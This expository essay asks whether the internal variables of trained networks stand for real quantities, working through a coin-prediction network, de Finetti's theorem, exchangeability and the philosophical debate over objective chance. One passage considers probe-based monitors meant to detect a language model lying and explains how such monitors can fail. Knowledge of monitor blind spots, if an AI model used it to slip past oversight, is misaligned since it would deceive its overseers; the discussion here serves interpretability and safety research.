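# Whether the internal variables of learned models represent real quantities or only organise predictions

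## What the question asks, and the terms it needs

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the function's outputs fit the data. Between input and output, the trained network computes other numbers, called activations, and nobody decides in advance what these should stand for. Researchers can often read familiar quantities from the activations, such as the position of a piece in a board game or whether a sentence is true. People disagree about how to interpret these quantities. A quantity might be something in the world that the network has come to track. It might be a part of the network that helps produce the output, whether or not it matches anything in the world. Or it might only be a convenient way to write down the network's predictions. Psychologists face a similar question about intelligence, which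 they cannot observe directly, and philosophers of science face one about electrons.

### The coin network

A small example shows most of the difficulty. Someone makes a large set of bent coins whose tendencies to land heads range evenly from never to always, flips each coin many times, and trains a network to predict each flip from the ones before it. The network receives only the flips, never the coins' biases. It is then given eight flips of a new coin, six of them heads, and predicts heads on the ninth with probability 0.7. A researcher finds a direction in the network's activations (a fixed weighted sum of them) whose value is also 0.7. The question is whether that value represents the coin's bias or only organises the network's predictions.

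The 0.7 is the probability of heads on the next flip for someone who began by treating every degree of bias as equally likely and then saw six heads in eight flips. Probability theory gives it as (6 + 1)/(8 + 2). It differs from the share of heads so far, which is 0.75, and it may also differ from the coin's long-run rate, since the coin might land heads 60% of the time if flipped for a year.

The bias is a *latent variable*, which a model of the data uses but nobody observes. If the coin has a tendency of 0.6 regardless of what anyone believes about it, then 0.6 is a *chance*. A *credence* is a degree of belief expressed as a probability, such as the 0.7 of a careful gambler who has watched the eight flips. The word "probability" ordinarily covers both. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (1998) puts a guess about which football team will win at the subjective end of the range, and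 the decay of a radioactive atom within the next minute at the objective end. Whether a network has beliefs is disputed, so calling its 0.7 a credence is already an interpretation. The neutral term is *predictive distribution*, which means the probabilities that a model gives to the next observation, here 0.7 for heads and 0.3 for tails.

The *posterior* is the distribution over the latent variable given the data, so it covers every possible bias of the coin, whereas the prediction covers only the two outcomes of the next flip. After six heads in eight flips, the posterior is broad, with a mean of 0.7, and leaves a probability of about 9% that the coin favours tails. After 69 heads in 98 flips, the prediction is still 0.7, but the posterior is narrow and almost none of its probability lies below one half. One more head moves the prediction to 0.73 in the short sequence and hardly changes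 it in the long one. A network that predicts well throughout a sequence must therefore work with more than the 0.7. It could compute something like a posterior, but it could equally well count heads and flips and divide at the end, with nothing inside it that resembles a distribution over biases.

An *internal variable* is a quantity that a trained network computes, such as the direction whose value was 0.7. The researcher found that direction with a *probe*, a simple model that she trained to estimate a quantity from the activations, using sequences for which she already knew the correct value. In an *intervention*, she changes the internal variable and observes the output. For example, she sets the direction's value to 0.2 and checks whether the predicted probability of heads falls.

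Some researchers use *feature* for a part of the network, and others use it for a property of the input, such as the colour red or a dog's snout. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, a post by a philosopher of mind, clears this up by distinguishing the *vehicle* of a representation, the thing inside that does the representing, from its *content*, the thing outside that it represents. In the coin network, the direction is the vehicle and the coin's bias is perhaps the content. It is safer to use "feature" only for the vehicle, meaning a unit, usually a direction in activation space, that researchers take to stand for one property of the input.

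### Real in the world, real in the network

"What is the 0.7?" combines two questions. The first is whether the coin has a bias, a chance of heads that would exist even if nobody had trained a network. The second is whether the network uses the variable that the probe identifies to make its prediction. People who call an internal variable "real" may be answering either question, and the two are easy to confuse.

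Suppose that the coin does have a bias, and that the probe reads a good estimate of it from the activations. The researcher sets the direction to 0.2, but the network goes on predicting 0.7, because it computes the prediction from counts that it keeps elsewhere. The bias is real, but the network doesn't use this variable to make the prediction. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) sorts the ways neuroscientists, computer scientists and philosophers talk about representation. On the loosest usage, an internal state represents whatever it carries information about, so a person's heart rate represents excitement. A stricter usage requires the information to be in a format that some later stage could use, which is what a probe tests. The strictest requires that the system does use it. Evidence for that usually comes from interventions, and a probe alone can't establish it.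 The choice of probe also matters. For example, the signals leaving the retina contain the identity of the object in view, but only a very elaborate decoder could extract it.

A computer program could replace the coins, producing heads and tails by a fixed rule from a hidden starting number. Every flip is then settled in advance, so the chance of heads is always 0 or 1. The network has no access to the starting number, so its best prediction may still be 0.7. An intervention may show that the network uses the direction the probe found to make this prediction. In that case the variable is a real part of the computation, but there is no bias for it to match. The program does have a long-run frequency of heads, which is also a fact about the world, but a frequency summarises the flips, and by "bias" people usually mean something that helps to produce them.

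A latent-variable model can fit data even when the trait its user had in mind is absent. *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2003) describes a demonstration in which the psychometrician Wood had people toss coins and treated the tosses as answers to test items. He compared the results with the Rasch model, a standard model of testing in which a person's hidden level on some trait fixes the probability of each right answer. The model fit perfectly, though nobody would conclude that the people had an ability to toss heads.

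The question about the network has fairly exact criteria. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, adapt three from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. Activations represent a property if they carry enough information about it for a probe to succeed, if the network uses that information, so that removing it worsens performance, and if they can misrepresent. They can misrepresent if copying in activations from a different input predictably makes the network process the present input as if it had a property it lacks. In the coin case, a researcher would copy in the state from a run of tails and check that the network then made the predictions it would make after that run. Even if a variable passed all three tests for a property like "proportion of heads in this sequence", it would still be an open question whether any bias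 lay behind the sequence.

### Three readings

On the *realist reading*, an internal variable stands for something that exists independently of the model's predictions. The 0.7 is an estimate of the coin's chance, and a slightly wrong one. Borsboom and colleagues argue for this position in psychology on the grounds that an estimate can be wrong, so there must be something for it to be wrong about. Their argument applies directly to learned models. Philosophers of science add the no-miracles argument, that the success of a theory would be astonishing if the theory weren't at least roughly true. Neither argument is conclusive. The 0.7 can be wrong in that 0.6 would predict the coming year's flips better, which requires only future flips, not a hidden chance. Bruno de Finetti's theorem, on when beliefs about a sequence can be expressed as uncertainty about a hidden parameter, provides the mathematics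 for this reply. The no-miracles argument depends on knowing how often successful theories are true in general, a base rate that its critics say nobody knows.

A realist should expect the variable to appear in networks of different designs. Culcu (2025), in *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning*, also derives this expectation from the view that networks discover real patterns. A realist should also expect the variable to keep working when circumstances change. Lopez-Paz (2026), in *Against All Likelihood*, counts a fact as objective if it stays the same under every admissible transformation. For example, physicists regard the space-time interval between two events as more fundamental than the length of a moving rod, because the length depends on the observer's speed and the interval does not. Likewise, a variable that represents the coin's chance should still work when another person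 flips the coin, provided that the change of person doesn't affect the chance. Agreement between networks is weaker evidence than this kind of stability, because networks trained on the same data can share the quirks of that data.

On the *instrumentalist reading*, the variable is a useful device for prediction or description and need not stand for anything further. An older doctrine held that theoretical terms refer to nothing. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen's view is milder and easier to defend. He holds that talk of unobservable things is meaningful, but that a person can accept a theory while believing only what it implies about observable ones. On his view, the coin may have a bias, but the coin network's good predictions give no one a reason to insist that it does.

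An instrumentalist should expect internal variables to depend on the network's design, its training objective and the probe, and to fail outside the conditions of training. For example, Lopez-Paz describes how a network could add three-digit binary numbers without error but fail on four-digit ones, because nothing in its training distinguished the rule for carrying from a table of sums. An instrumentalist should also expect rival variables to do equally well. In the statistics of personality, a model with five continuous traits and a model with six distinct types of person can imply exactly the same averages and correlations. Borsboom and colleagues repeat the common objection that instrumentalists can't explain why the predictive machinery works. Operationalism, a stricter related view, has a more serious problem. It holds that a latent variable is nothing beyond the procedure that measures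 it, so two different tests could never measure the same intelligence, nor two different probes the same bias.

The intermediate position holds that only the structure of relations among states is real. It derives from an argument by the philosopher John Worrall, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism* (2007) sets out. In the nineteenth century, Fresnel explained light as a vibration in a solid ether. Maxwell's electromagnetic theory dropped the solid ether but kept much of the mathematical form of Fresnel's account. Worrall concluded that successful theories tend to be right about structure and often wrong about what has that structure. He meant this as a limit on what people can know, but other structural realists go further and hold that structure is what fundamentally exists.

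In the coin case, one network might hold the number 0.7, another its log-odds (about 0.85), and a third a position on a curve through several directions. The three have no single number in common, but they can share relations. In each, a head can move the state one way and a tail move it back, and heads-then-tails can lead to the same place as tails-then-heads. A structural realist should expect the variables of different networks to agree after translation, and the pattern of relations to stay the same even if we change our account of what the variable stands for. With enough freedom in the translation, almost any two sets of states will match, so the claim has content only if the permitted translations are few and simple. Shared structure may also come from a shared training method. Culcu uses the term *structural idealism* for the view that people impose structures on experience in order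 to organise and predict it.

The same dispute arises about the parts of the network itself. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare features to subatomic particles, unseen things that researchers must posit and then discover. But Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, doubt that there is one correct way to divide a network into parts.

### What depends on the answer

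These distinctions matter to anyone who monitors a model by reading its internal variables. One hope is to detect when a language model is lying. On the usual philosophical definition, which Williams and colleagues apply to this problem, to lie is to assert something one does not believe, so a lie detector would look for an internal variable that works like a belief and compare it with the model's output. This can go wrong in two ways, which correspond to the two questions. The variable may track truth but play no part in producing the answer, which makes it a poor guide to what the model is about to do. Or the model may use the variable, but the variable may stand for something that merely coincided with truth in the examples used to build the probe, such as what most people would say. The monitor would then fail on statements where popular opinion and truth diverge, which may be the statements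 it was meant to check. An instrumentalist can rely on a monitor as long as conditions stay close to those in which she tested it. Trusting it beyond those conditions requires a further reason, such as the variable standing for something stable in the world.

Several kinds of evidence address different parts of the problem. Mathematicians have proved when beliefs can take the form of uncertainty about a hidden parameter, and when data can determine which latent variable produced them. Researchers can test whether a model's predictions are coherent enough to fit any hidden parameter. They can also train small networks on data from a source they built and compare the internal variables with the known truth, which mostly gives evidence about how the variables relate to the world. To learn what role the variables play in the network, researchers can intervene on them. Nobody can specify the process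 that generated a large model's data, so for these models researchers have to rely on comparisons between models, between training runs, and between methods of extracting features from the same model.

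## What exchangeability and de Finetti's theorem prove

A person can give a probability to every sequence of heads and tails, such as 1/12 to heads-heads-tails, without having an opinion about the coin's bias. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that if her probabilities have a certain symmetry, they are exactly those of someone who thinks the coin has a fixed but unknown bias. He presented the result at a congress in Bologna in 1928 and developed it in *La prévision* (1937). According to Cifarelli and Regazzini's *De Finetti's Contribution to Probability and Statistics* (1996), the French mathematician Jules Haag had described the same symmetry in Toronto in 1924, but his proof was incomplete.

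### Exchangeability and independence

A person's probabilities for a sequence of coin flips are *exchangeable* if reordering the results never changes the probability. Writing H for heads and T for tails, she must give HHT, HTH and THH the same probability, so only the number of heads matters. Specifying probabilities for all the sequences of ten flips normally takes 1,023 numbers, but with exchangeability it takes ten, according to a formula in *Exchangeability, Representation Theorems, and Subjectivity* (Poirier, 2010).

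A person usually assigns exchangeable probabilities to coin flips because she knows of nothing that distinguishes one flip from another. If she thought the coin was wearing down as she flipped it, her probabilities would depend on the order of the results. Fortini and Petrone (2024), in *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics*, stress that for de Finetti exchangeability described a person's information, not a physical property of the sequence.

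Flips are *independent* if learning some of the results leaves the probabilities of the others unchanged. Suppose she is certain that the coin lands heads with probability 0.7 on each flip, whatever the other results are. Her probability for two heads and a tail is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 in any order, so her probabilities are exchangeable. But because she treats the flips as independent, she can't learn from them, and after fifty tails in a row she still gives heads a probability of 0.7 on the next flip.

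The gambler who treats every bias as equally likely gives heads a probability of 1/2 on the first flip and, if it lands heads, 2/3 on the second. Her probabilities are exchangeable but not independent. Each result gives her evidence about the others, even though one flip has no physical effect on the next.

### The theorem and why it holds

Take an infinite sequence of flips, and suppose that a person's probabilities are exchangeable for every finite part of it. Then there is exactly one probability distribution μ on the numbers from 0 to 1 such that, for every n and every particular sequence of n flips with s heads,

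P(sequence) = ∫₀¹ θˢ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ˢ dμ(θ).

The left side is her probability for that sequence, and it concerns only flips. On the right, θ serves as the bias. The expression θˢ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ˢ is the probability of the sequence if the flips are independent and each lands heads with probability θ, with one factor of θ for each head and one of 1 − θ for each tail. The integral averages this probability over all possible values of θ, weighted by the *mixing measure* μ. Bayesian statisticians call μ her *prior*, the distribution over an unknown quantity before any data arrive. If μ puts all its weight on 0.7, the flips are independent with a known probability of heads.

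The converse is easy to prove. If the flips are independent given an unknown bias, their probabilities are exchangeable, because the expression inside the integral depends only on the number of heads and tails. In the other direction, de Finetti assumed only the symmetry and derived from it the parameter, the independence of the flips given the parameter, and the prior. In a post on the blog Bayesian Spectacles, *Struggling with de Finetti's Representation Theorem*, the psychologist Eric-Jan Wagenmakers wonders why statisticians celebrate the theorem, since averaging over an unknown parameter is what Bayesians do anyway. That is a fair description of the converse, which assumes the parameter that de Finetti derived.

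Cifarelli and Regazzini give a proof that follows an argument by the Russian mathematician Khinchin. It begins by showing that the running frequency of heads converges. For an infinite exchangeable sequence, the expected squared difference between the frequency after n flips and the frequency at any later point is at most 1/(4n). After 10,000 flips, the typical difference is therefore at most half a percentage point.

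Suppose someone tells her that the first N flips contain M heads, but not in what order. By exchangeability, every order is equally probable for her, so her probabilities for the first few flips are the same as for drawing balls without replacement from an urn that holds N balls, M of them marked H. With 7 heads in 10 flips, the probability that the sequence begins HHT is 7/10 × 6/9 × 3/8, or 0.175. With 700 heads in 1,000 flips, it is 0.1472, close to the 0.147 for independent flips with θ = 0.7.

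As N grows, removing a few balls makes less and less difference to what remains in the urn. In the limit the draws are independent, and the probability of H on each is the limiting frequency. She doesn't know what that frequency will be, so she averages over its possible values using her probability distribution for it, which is μ.

### An urn and a coin

Pólya's urn shows that the theorem assumes little about what produces a sequence. The urn starts with one ball marked H and one marked T. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with a new ball of the same kind, and repeats. The probability of HHT is 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4, which is 1/12. The probability of THH is 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4, which is also 1/12. In general, a particular sequence of n draws with s H's has probability s!(n − s)!/(n + 1)! whatever the order of the H's and T's, so the draws are exchangeable.

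By the theorem, some mixing measure must reproduce these numbers, and the uniform distribution, which gives every value of θ equal weight, does so. For HHT and THH the integral is

∫₀¹ θ²(1 − θ) dθ = 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12.

After 7 H's in 10 draws the urn holds 8 H balls and 4 T balls, so the probability of H on the next draw is 8/12. The calculation with a hidden parameter gives the same answer. Starting from a uniform prior, the posterior is proportional to θ⁷(1 − θ)³. The probability of another H is the mean of this posterior:

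∫₀¹ θ⁸(1 − θ)³ dθ ÷ ∫₀¹ θ⁷(1 − θ)³ dθ = 8/12.

The forecast after s heads in n flips is (s + 1)/(n + 2), which gives the coin network's forecast of 0.7 after six heads in eight flips.

If the urn starts with a balls marked H and b marked T, the mixing measure is a *beta distribution*, whose density is proportional to θᵃ⁻¹(1 − θ)ᵇ⁻¹. After n draws with s heads, this density is multiplied by θˢ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ˢ, so the posterior is again a beta distribution, with a + s in place of a and b + n − s in place of b. The urn now holds a + s balls marked H and b + n − s marked T, so the forecast probability of heads on the next draw is (a + s)/(a + b + n). Poirier cites a converse result of Diaconis and Ylvisaker, as do Fortini and Petrone. If the forecast is always a linear function of the share of heads so far, the prior must be a beta distribution.

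Suppose someone picks a coin's bias uniformly at random between 0 and 1, then flips the coin repeatedly. Every sequence of heads and tails has the same probability from this coin as from Pólya's urn, so no record of results, however long, could show which of the two produced it. Yet only the coin has a bias before the first result. The urn always starts with one ball of each kind, and its long-run share of H's depends on the chance results of the draws, especially the early ones. Secretly swapping the first ball drawn for one of the other kind would change that share, but turning the coin over after it landed would not change its bias.

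A network trained on sequences from the urn would receive data from the same distribution as one trained on sequences from such coins. If both learned to predict perfectly, the theorem would assign the same uniform mixing measure to their forecasts, whether they computed a posterior or only kept counts.

Fortini and Petrone make a related point with an urn whose contents are fixed but unknown to the person drawing from it. She assigns the same probabilities to the draws as if someone had picked the contents at random from her prior. Nobody picked them that way, so the prior describes what she knows about the urn, not how it was filled.

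### The parameter as a function of the observations

In the theorem, θ is the limit of the running frequency of heads, so anyone who could see the whole infinite sequence would know θ exactly. Ye and Namkoong (2024), in *Exchangeable Sequence Models Quantify Uncertainty Over Latent Concepts*, credit this result to de Finetti and to a 1955 paper by Edwin Hewitt and Leonard Savage. θ is thus "latent" in a weak sense. A person who has seen ten flips can't observe it, but only because she hasn't seen the rest. Her posterior over θ expresses her uncertainty about where the frequency will settle.

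Only one mixing measure μ can fit her probabilities. Her probabilities for H, HH, HHH and so on are the averages of θ, θ², θ³ and so on under μ, and because θ lies between 0 and 1, these averages determine the whole distribution. She could label the possible coins differently, for example by their log-odds instead of their probability of heads, without changing how much weight she gave to each coin.

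The limit exists with probability 1, but that probability is her own degree of belief. Poirier notes that the theorem commits her to believing in θ "in his/her personal world, not necessarily in the physical universe". Suppose the flips arrive in alternating blocks of heads and tails, each ten times as long as the one before. The running frequency then swings up and down forever and has no limit. She gave such a sequence probability 0, but it can still happen. If the flips simply alternate, the frequency settles at one half. If she forecasts by the urn's rule, she will keep giving heads a probability close to one half however many perfect alternations she sees, because exchangeability rules out learning from the order.

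Hewitt and Savage extended the theorem from heads and tails to much more general observations. The hidden parameter is then a whole probability distribution rather than a single number, and the accumulated data approach it as the sequence grows. Few people can say how plausible they find each possible distribution of human heights, for example, so statisticians look for further symmetries that reduce the parameter to something manageable. Poirier describes one for sequences of real numbers. The first n values are the coordinates of a point in n-dimensional space, and rotating the point about the origin never changes its probability density. If this holds for every n, the values behave like independent draws from a bell curve centred on zero, and only its width is unknown.

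### Finite sequences and weaker symmetries

The theorem requires a sequence that could continue forever, and it can fail for a sequence of only two results. For example, if an urn holds one ball marked H and one marked T, and we draw both without replacement, the second result is always the opposite of the first. HT and TH each have probability 1/2, so the pair is exchangeable. In a mixture, the probability of HH would be the average of θ². Here it is zero, so θ would have to be 0 with certainty. But the probability of TT is also zero, which would require θ to be 1 with certainty, so no mixing measure fits the pair. *Finite de Finetti bounds in relative entropy* (Gavalakis, Johnson and Kontoyiannis, 2024) attributes the example to the statistician Persi Diaconis.

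In a mixture, a head can only raise the probability of another head or leave it unchanged, but drawing without replacement lowers it. Kerns and Székely (2006), in *Definetti’s Theorem for Abstract Finite Exchangeable Sequences*, show that the correlation between two flips in a mixture is proportional to the variance of θ, which can't be negative. They also show that a negative correlation limits how far a sequence can extend while remaining exchangeable. With a correlation of −0.01, it can't go much beyond a hundred flips.

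The failure becomes less serious as the sequence grows. Diaconis and Freedman, in *Finite Exchangeable Sequences* (1980), consider the first k items of an exchangeable sequence of length n, where each item can take c different values. They prove that the distribution of those k items differs from the nearest mixture of independent sequences by at most 2ck/n. For coin flips, c is 2 and the bound is 4k/n. If the items can take infinitely many values, the bound is k(k − 1)/n.

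Diaconis and Freedman measure the difference on a scale from 0 to 2, as twice the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. If a network gives exchangeable probabilities to sequences of up to 1,000 flips, the bound for the first 10 flips is 0.04, so some genuine mixture matches the network's probability for every event to within two percentage points. For the first 500 flips the bound is 2, the maximum of the scale, so it rules nothing out. They also give examples showing that no bound could shrink at a faster rate.

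Their main tool is the proof's comparison between drawing with and without replacement. Any finite exchangeable sequence is exactly a mixture of draws without replacement from urns that are fully emptied, where the unknown quantity is the number of H balls in the urn. That number is also a function of the observations, since it equals the number of heads in the full sequence. Replacing these draws with independent flips is the only step that introduces an approximation.

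Kerns and Székely get an exact formula with independent flips by allowing negative weights. For the two opposite draws, they put a weight of 2 on θ = 1/2 and −1/2 on each of θ = 0 and θ = 1. The weights sum to 1. The probability of HH is 2 × 1/4 − 1/2 = 0, as required, and the probability of HT is 2 × 1/4 = 1/2. They prove that such a *signed mixture* exists for every finite exchangeable sequence, whatever values its items take. But a weight of −1/2 can't be anyone's degree of belief that the coin always lands tails, so the mixture can't be interpreted as uncertainty about a parameter.

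Many sequences aren't exchangeable, but some of these have a weaker symmetry that still implies a hidden parameter. Someone who flips two different coins may think that reordering the results of either coin leaves the probability unchanged, but that swapping results between the coins may change it. De Finetti called this *partial exchangeability*, and it leads to two hidden biases with a joint distribution, so flips of one coin can be informative about the other. In *Markov exchangeability*, the probability of a sequence depends only on its first item and on how often each item follows each other item. HHTHT and HTHHT must then have equal probabilities, since both start with H and contain one HH, two HTs and one TH. HHHTT may have a different probability, although it has the same number of heads. Diaconis and Freedman proved that if a Markov exchangeable sequence is certain to keep returning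 to its starting state, it is a mixture of *Markov chains*, processes in which the next item depends only on the present one. The hidden parameter is then a table of transition probabilities, such as the chance that a head follows a tail.

### Starting from forecasts

Textbook Bayesian statistics starts with a parameter, a prior and a rule for how the parameter produces data, and derives forecasts from them. In the predictive approach, a statistician starts with the forecasts, specifying one for the first item, one for the second given the first, and so on. Multiplying the forecast probabilities gives the probability of any sequence, and the parameter, if there is one, follows from the forecasts.

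Fortini and Petrone give two conditions that are jointly necessary and sufficient for a set of forecasts to be exchangeable. The forecast must not depend on the order of past results, and swapping the next two results must not change their joint probability. Pólya's urn satisfies both. After 7 heads in 10 draws, for example, the probability of H then T is 8/12 × 4/13, which equals the probability of T then H, 4/12 × 8/13. Another forecaster begins at one half and afterwards always forecasts the midpoint between one half and the share of heads so far. Her forecasts meet the first condition but not the second. She gives HHT a probability of 3/32 and HTH a probability of 2/32, so her forecasts have no mixing measure, although each one alone would look reasonable.

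The *martingale property*, a weaker condition than exchangeability, also produces a parameter. It requires that, given the same data, a person's forecast for any later item equals her forecast for the next one. Fortini and Petrone report that this condition makes the forecasts and the running frequency converge, with probability 1, on the same limit. An altered Pólya's urn satisfies it without being exchangeable. If the person adds two new balls after the second draw instead of one, the expected share of H balls still stays the same from draw to draw. But HHT now has probability 1/15 and THH has 1/10, because the second draw affects the urn more than the first. Researchers have used the martingale property to test language models.

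Fong, Holmes and Walker (2021), in *Martingale posterior distributions*, turned the idea into a general method. They trace all statistical uncertainty to missing observations, reasoning that anyone with data on the whole population would know the parameter. Starting with the observed data and a forecasting rule, the statistician draws the next observation at random from the forecast, adds it to the data, updates the forecast, and continues until she has a very long artificial sequence. She then computes the quantity of interest, such as the share of heads, from the completed sequence. Repeating the whole procedure many times gives a distribution of values, which serves as the posterior.

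With Pólya's urn, she would start from 8 H balls and 4 T balls and run the urn for many thousands of draws. The final share of H's would differ from run to run, with an average of 8/12 and a standard deviation of about 0.13. The distribution of these shares approaches the one proportional to θ⁷(1 − θ)³, which is the posterior for the coin's bias, even though the simulation has no bias parameter. The mathematician Joseph Doob had proved that simulating the future in this way recovers the usual posterior whenever the forecasts come from a Bayesian model. Fong and colleagues extended the method to forecasting rules for which nobody had written down a prior. Later work has applied it to survival times, in *A Predictive Approach to Bayesian Nonparametric Survival Analysis* (2022), and to sorting data into groups, in *Model-free Bayesian Clustering and Multimodal Posterior Summarisation* (2026).

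A language model is a forecasting rule, since it gives probabilities for what comes next. Ye and Namkoong point out that if a model's forecasts are exchangeable, having it generate many long continuations is equivalent to drawing from a posterior. They apply this to whole documents or question-answer pairs, because word order within a document matters.

A posterior obtained from forecasts is only as good as the forecasting rule. Fortini and Petrone show that the posterior's width depends on how much the forecasts move when new data arrive. A person who forecasts 0.7 whatever the data satisfies the martingale property. All her simulated futures settle at 0.7, so her posterior has no width, even though she has learned nothing from the data.

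## Whether the theorem counts for or against a real chance

De Finetti's theorem implies that a person with exchangeable credences about a coin's tosses forecasts exactly as if the coin had an unknown bias, whether or not she believes it has one. De Finetti declared in the preface to his *Theory of Probability* (1974) that probability does not exist. He could use the theorem to explain why people seem to learn about unknown chances even if there are none. The theorem settles less of the dispute about real chances than either side has hoped. Some philosophers accept de Finetti's explanation but not his claim that probability does not exist, and others think good forecasts are hard to understand unless chances are real.

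### The argument that nobody needs chances

The argument is easiest to follow with two people who watch the same coin.

1. The realist thinks that the coin has a fixed chance of heads. She spreads her credence over its possible values and treats the flips as independent given the chance. On the supposition that the chance is 0.6, she gives heads a credence of 0.6.
2. The sceptic has no opinion about chances. He has credences only about sequences of flips, and they are exchangeable.
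3. By the theorem, exactly one mixing measure reproduces his credences. If it matches the realist's prior, the two of them agree on the probability of every sequence.
4. They therefore make the same forecast after any run of results, and they accept the same bets.
5. His inferences are as good as hers, and his assume no chance. So a chance need not exist for the usual inferences to be sound.

*Chance is in the Map, not the Territory* (Herrmann, Levinstein and Mohseni, 2025), published on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, defends this argument. One of its examples is a doctor who gives a treatment a 60% chance of success. On their account, she regards patients' outcomes as exchangeable and has seen enough of them for her posterior to concentrate near 0.6. She isn't reporting a property of the drug. They extend the argument to machine learning, where engineers usually assume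 that their training examples are independent draws from one fixed distribution. They argue that this assumption can simply express the engineer's judgement that the order of the examples doesn't matter, so it need not describe the world.

Their version comes from Brian Skyrms's *Pragmatics and Empiricism* (1984). *De Finetti's Gambit* (Schwarz 2025) explains that Skyrms reduced a person's confidence in a statement like "the coin favours heads" to her credences about flips. He did not try to define chance. The statement itself can't be translated into one about flips, since a coin that favours heads can still land tails every time. After six heads in eight flips, the gambler is 91% confident that the coin favours heads, because her posterior puts that much weight above one half.

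Skyrms and the statistician Persi Diaconis later wrote that "if we dispense with objective chance, nothing is lost". Schwarz thinks this is an exaggeration. Physicists say that radioactive isotopes have half-lives, and anyone who refuses to say anything about chances can't agree with them.

Schwarz does think realists have a problem of their own. Suppose God makes a world with real chances by setting a dial for the coin's chance of heads and then choosing the result of each flip. Every sequence of results is compatible with every setting except 0 and 1, so it is hard to see why the results should be evidence about the dial. A realist can answer that a setting of 0.5 makes it very probable that about half the flips land heads. But "probable" here refers to the chances the dial sets, and the realist needs a further assumption to get from those chances to credences. The sceptic avoids this problem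 by replacing the dial with the long-run share of heads. The results are evidence about that share because they count towards it.

De Finetti went further than Skyrms. According to *On de Finetti's instrumentalist philosophy of probability* (Berkovitz, 2019), he held that no objective interpretation of probability makes sense, so a person's probability can't be a guess at an objective one. He regarded probabilities as instruments for managing uncertainty and assigned them only to events that someone could verify. When an interviewer suggested that science aims to get closer to the truth, he replied that if we knew where the truth was, we would go straight there, and that if we don't know, we can't tell how far away we are. He also thought that evidence couldn't refute a probabilistic theory, because such a theory rules out no possible result. Scientists might still replace a theory that forecast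 badly with one that forecast better.

Berkovitz argues that critics misread de Finetti when they make the common complaint that, on this view, any coherent credences are as good as any others. He argues that coherent credences can differ greatly in usefulness, and that de Finetti wanted people to reach theirs by rigorous reasoning from everything they knew. Dawid (2018), in *Bruno de Finetti’s Objectivity*, similarly argues that probability is a feature of a person's description of the world, and that she should aim for a good description. Costa, in *What De Finetti Really Meant When He Said “PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST”*, distinguishes de Finetti's view from the statistician David Spiegelhalter's milder one, defended in *Nature* in 2024, that people do well to act as if probabilities existed.

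De Finetti treated even symmetry as a matter of personal judgement. In his 1974 preface, which Wagenmakers reproduces in *PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST (Part IV)*, he asks why a physical symmetry should oblige anyone to give two cases the same probability, and which symmetries would count. He then reverses the principle, so that a symmetry matters if it leads someone to judge the cases equally probable. Berkovitz adds that beliefs about symmetrical objects often prompt such judgements.

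### From "not needed" to "not there"

None of the five steps shows that chances don't exist. Suppose an urn holds 60 red marbles and 40 blue ones, and a person who can't see inside draws one marble at a time and puts it back. Her credences about the colours are exchangeable, so she can forecast well without any opinion about the contents, and the whole argument applies to her. But her posterior concentrates around 0.6 because 60 of the 100 marbles are red, which anyone could check by counting them.

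Herrmann and colleagues give the example of an urn of red and blue marbles, and say that the person drawing from it isn't discovering a true chance. They may be right about chance, since the position of her hand might determine each draw, but she is still learning a fact about the urn. Many latent variables are ordinary hidden facts of this kind, such as the position of a piece on a board that the observer can't see, and the argument gives no reason to doubt that they are real.

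In the discussion below the post, Herrmann concedes that the theorem doesn't rule out chances and shows only that standard statistical reasoning can do without them. He still thinks the theorem gives strong evidence, in many contexts, against treating chance as a thing in the world. The commenter TAG disputes this, arguing that probabilities in people's heads would be evidence against probabilities in the world only if the two excluded each other, which they don't. For example, a physicist might start with a credence of 0.5 that each particle in a series will have its spin up, observe that half of them do, and end with a credence of 0.5, which could also be the real chance. TAG therefore thinks the choice is between subjective probability alone and subjective probability together with chance.

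The remaining argument is parsimony, the principle that we shouldn't believe in things we don't need. TAG argues that it helps little, because whether chance or deterministic laws seem to be the extra assumption depends on which a person takes as the default. Whether we need chance also depends on what we need it for. The sceptic can predict future flips from past ones without it, but his credences about these flips imply nothing about what would happen if someone bent the coin further, whereas a theory of the coin's shape and motion might. Even so, parsimony would at most justify having no opinion about chances, which is van Fraassen's attitude to unobservable things in general.

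De Finetti sometimes described his theory as neutral. In a paper for the Second Berkeley Symposium, he called it the proper ground for comparing views of probability without prejudging anyone's opinion, because it only leaves out restrictions that the other theories impose. He also wrote that probabilistic reasoning has nothing to do with the controversies over determinism and realism, and if that is right, the theorem can't settle them.

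The third step of the argument also needs a sequence that could go on indefinitely, since the theorem can fail for a finite one. Schwarz requires that a person's credences about the first few flips stay the same whatever she learns about how many flips there will be, so the argument doesn't need an actual infinite sequence of flips. This requirement is usually reasonable, but it is an additional judgement about the situation.

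### Realist replies

Some credences predict better than others, and realists say that chances explain why. Another commenter on the post, cubefox, imagines a person who is only 10% confident that a perfectly symmetrical coin will land heads. Her credence is consistent with the rules of probability, but she will predict badly. Suppose the coin lands heads in half of 100 flips. The Brier score is the average squared gap between forecast and result, with heads as 1 and tails as 0, so lower is better. She scores 0.41, while a person who always forecasts one half scores 0.25.

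De Finetti could accept all of this. Berkovitz reports that de Finetti came to prefer the Brier score to betting as a way of measuring probabilities, and also used it to judge how well they track events. TAG similarly argues that a person can show she has good credences by winning bets, even if every flip is determined in advance. Neither answer explains why the coin keeps landing heads about half the time, but the coin's symmetry and the way people flip coins might explain that without any further quantity called chance.

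Radioactive decay is harder to explain in this way. Gillies (2000), in *The subjective theory*, observes that physicists can calculate the probability that an atom of a given uranium isotope will decay within a year, and that this probability looks as objective as the isotope's mass. Frank Ramsey, who developed the subjective theory independently of de Finetti in the 1920s, accepted that there might be two concepts of probability, one of them objective. De Finetti insisted that every probability was subjective, and used exchangeability to account for those that seemed objective.

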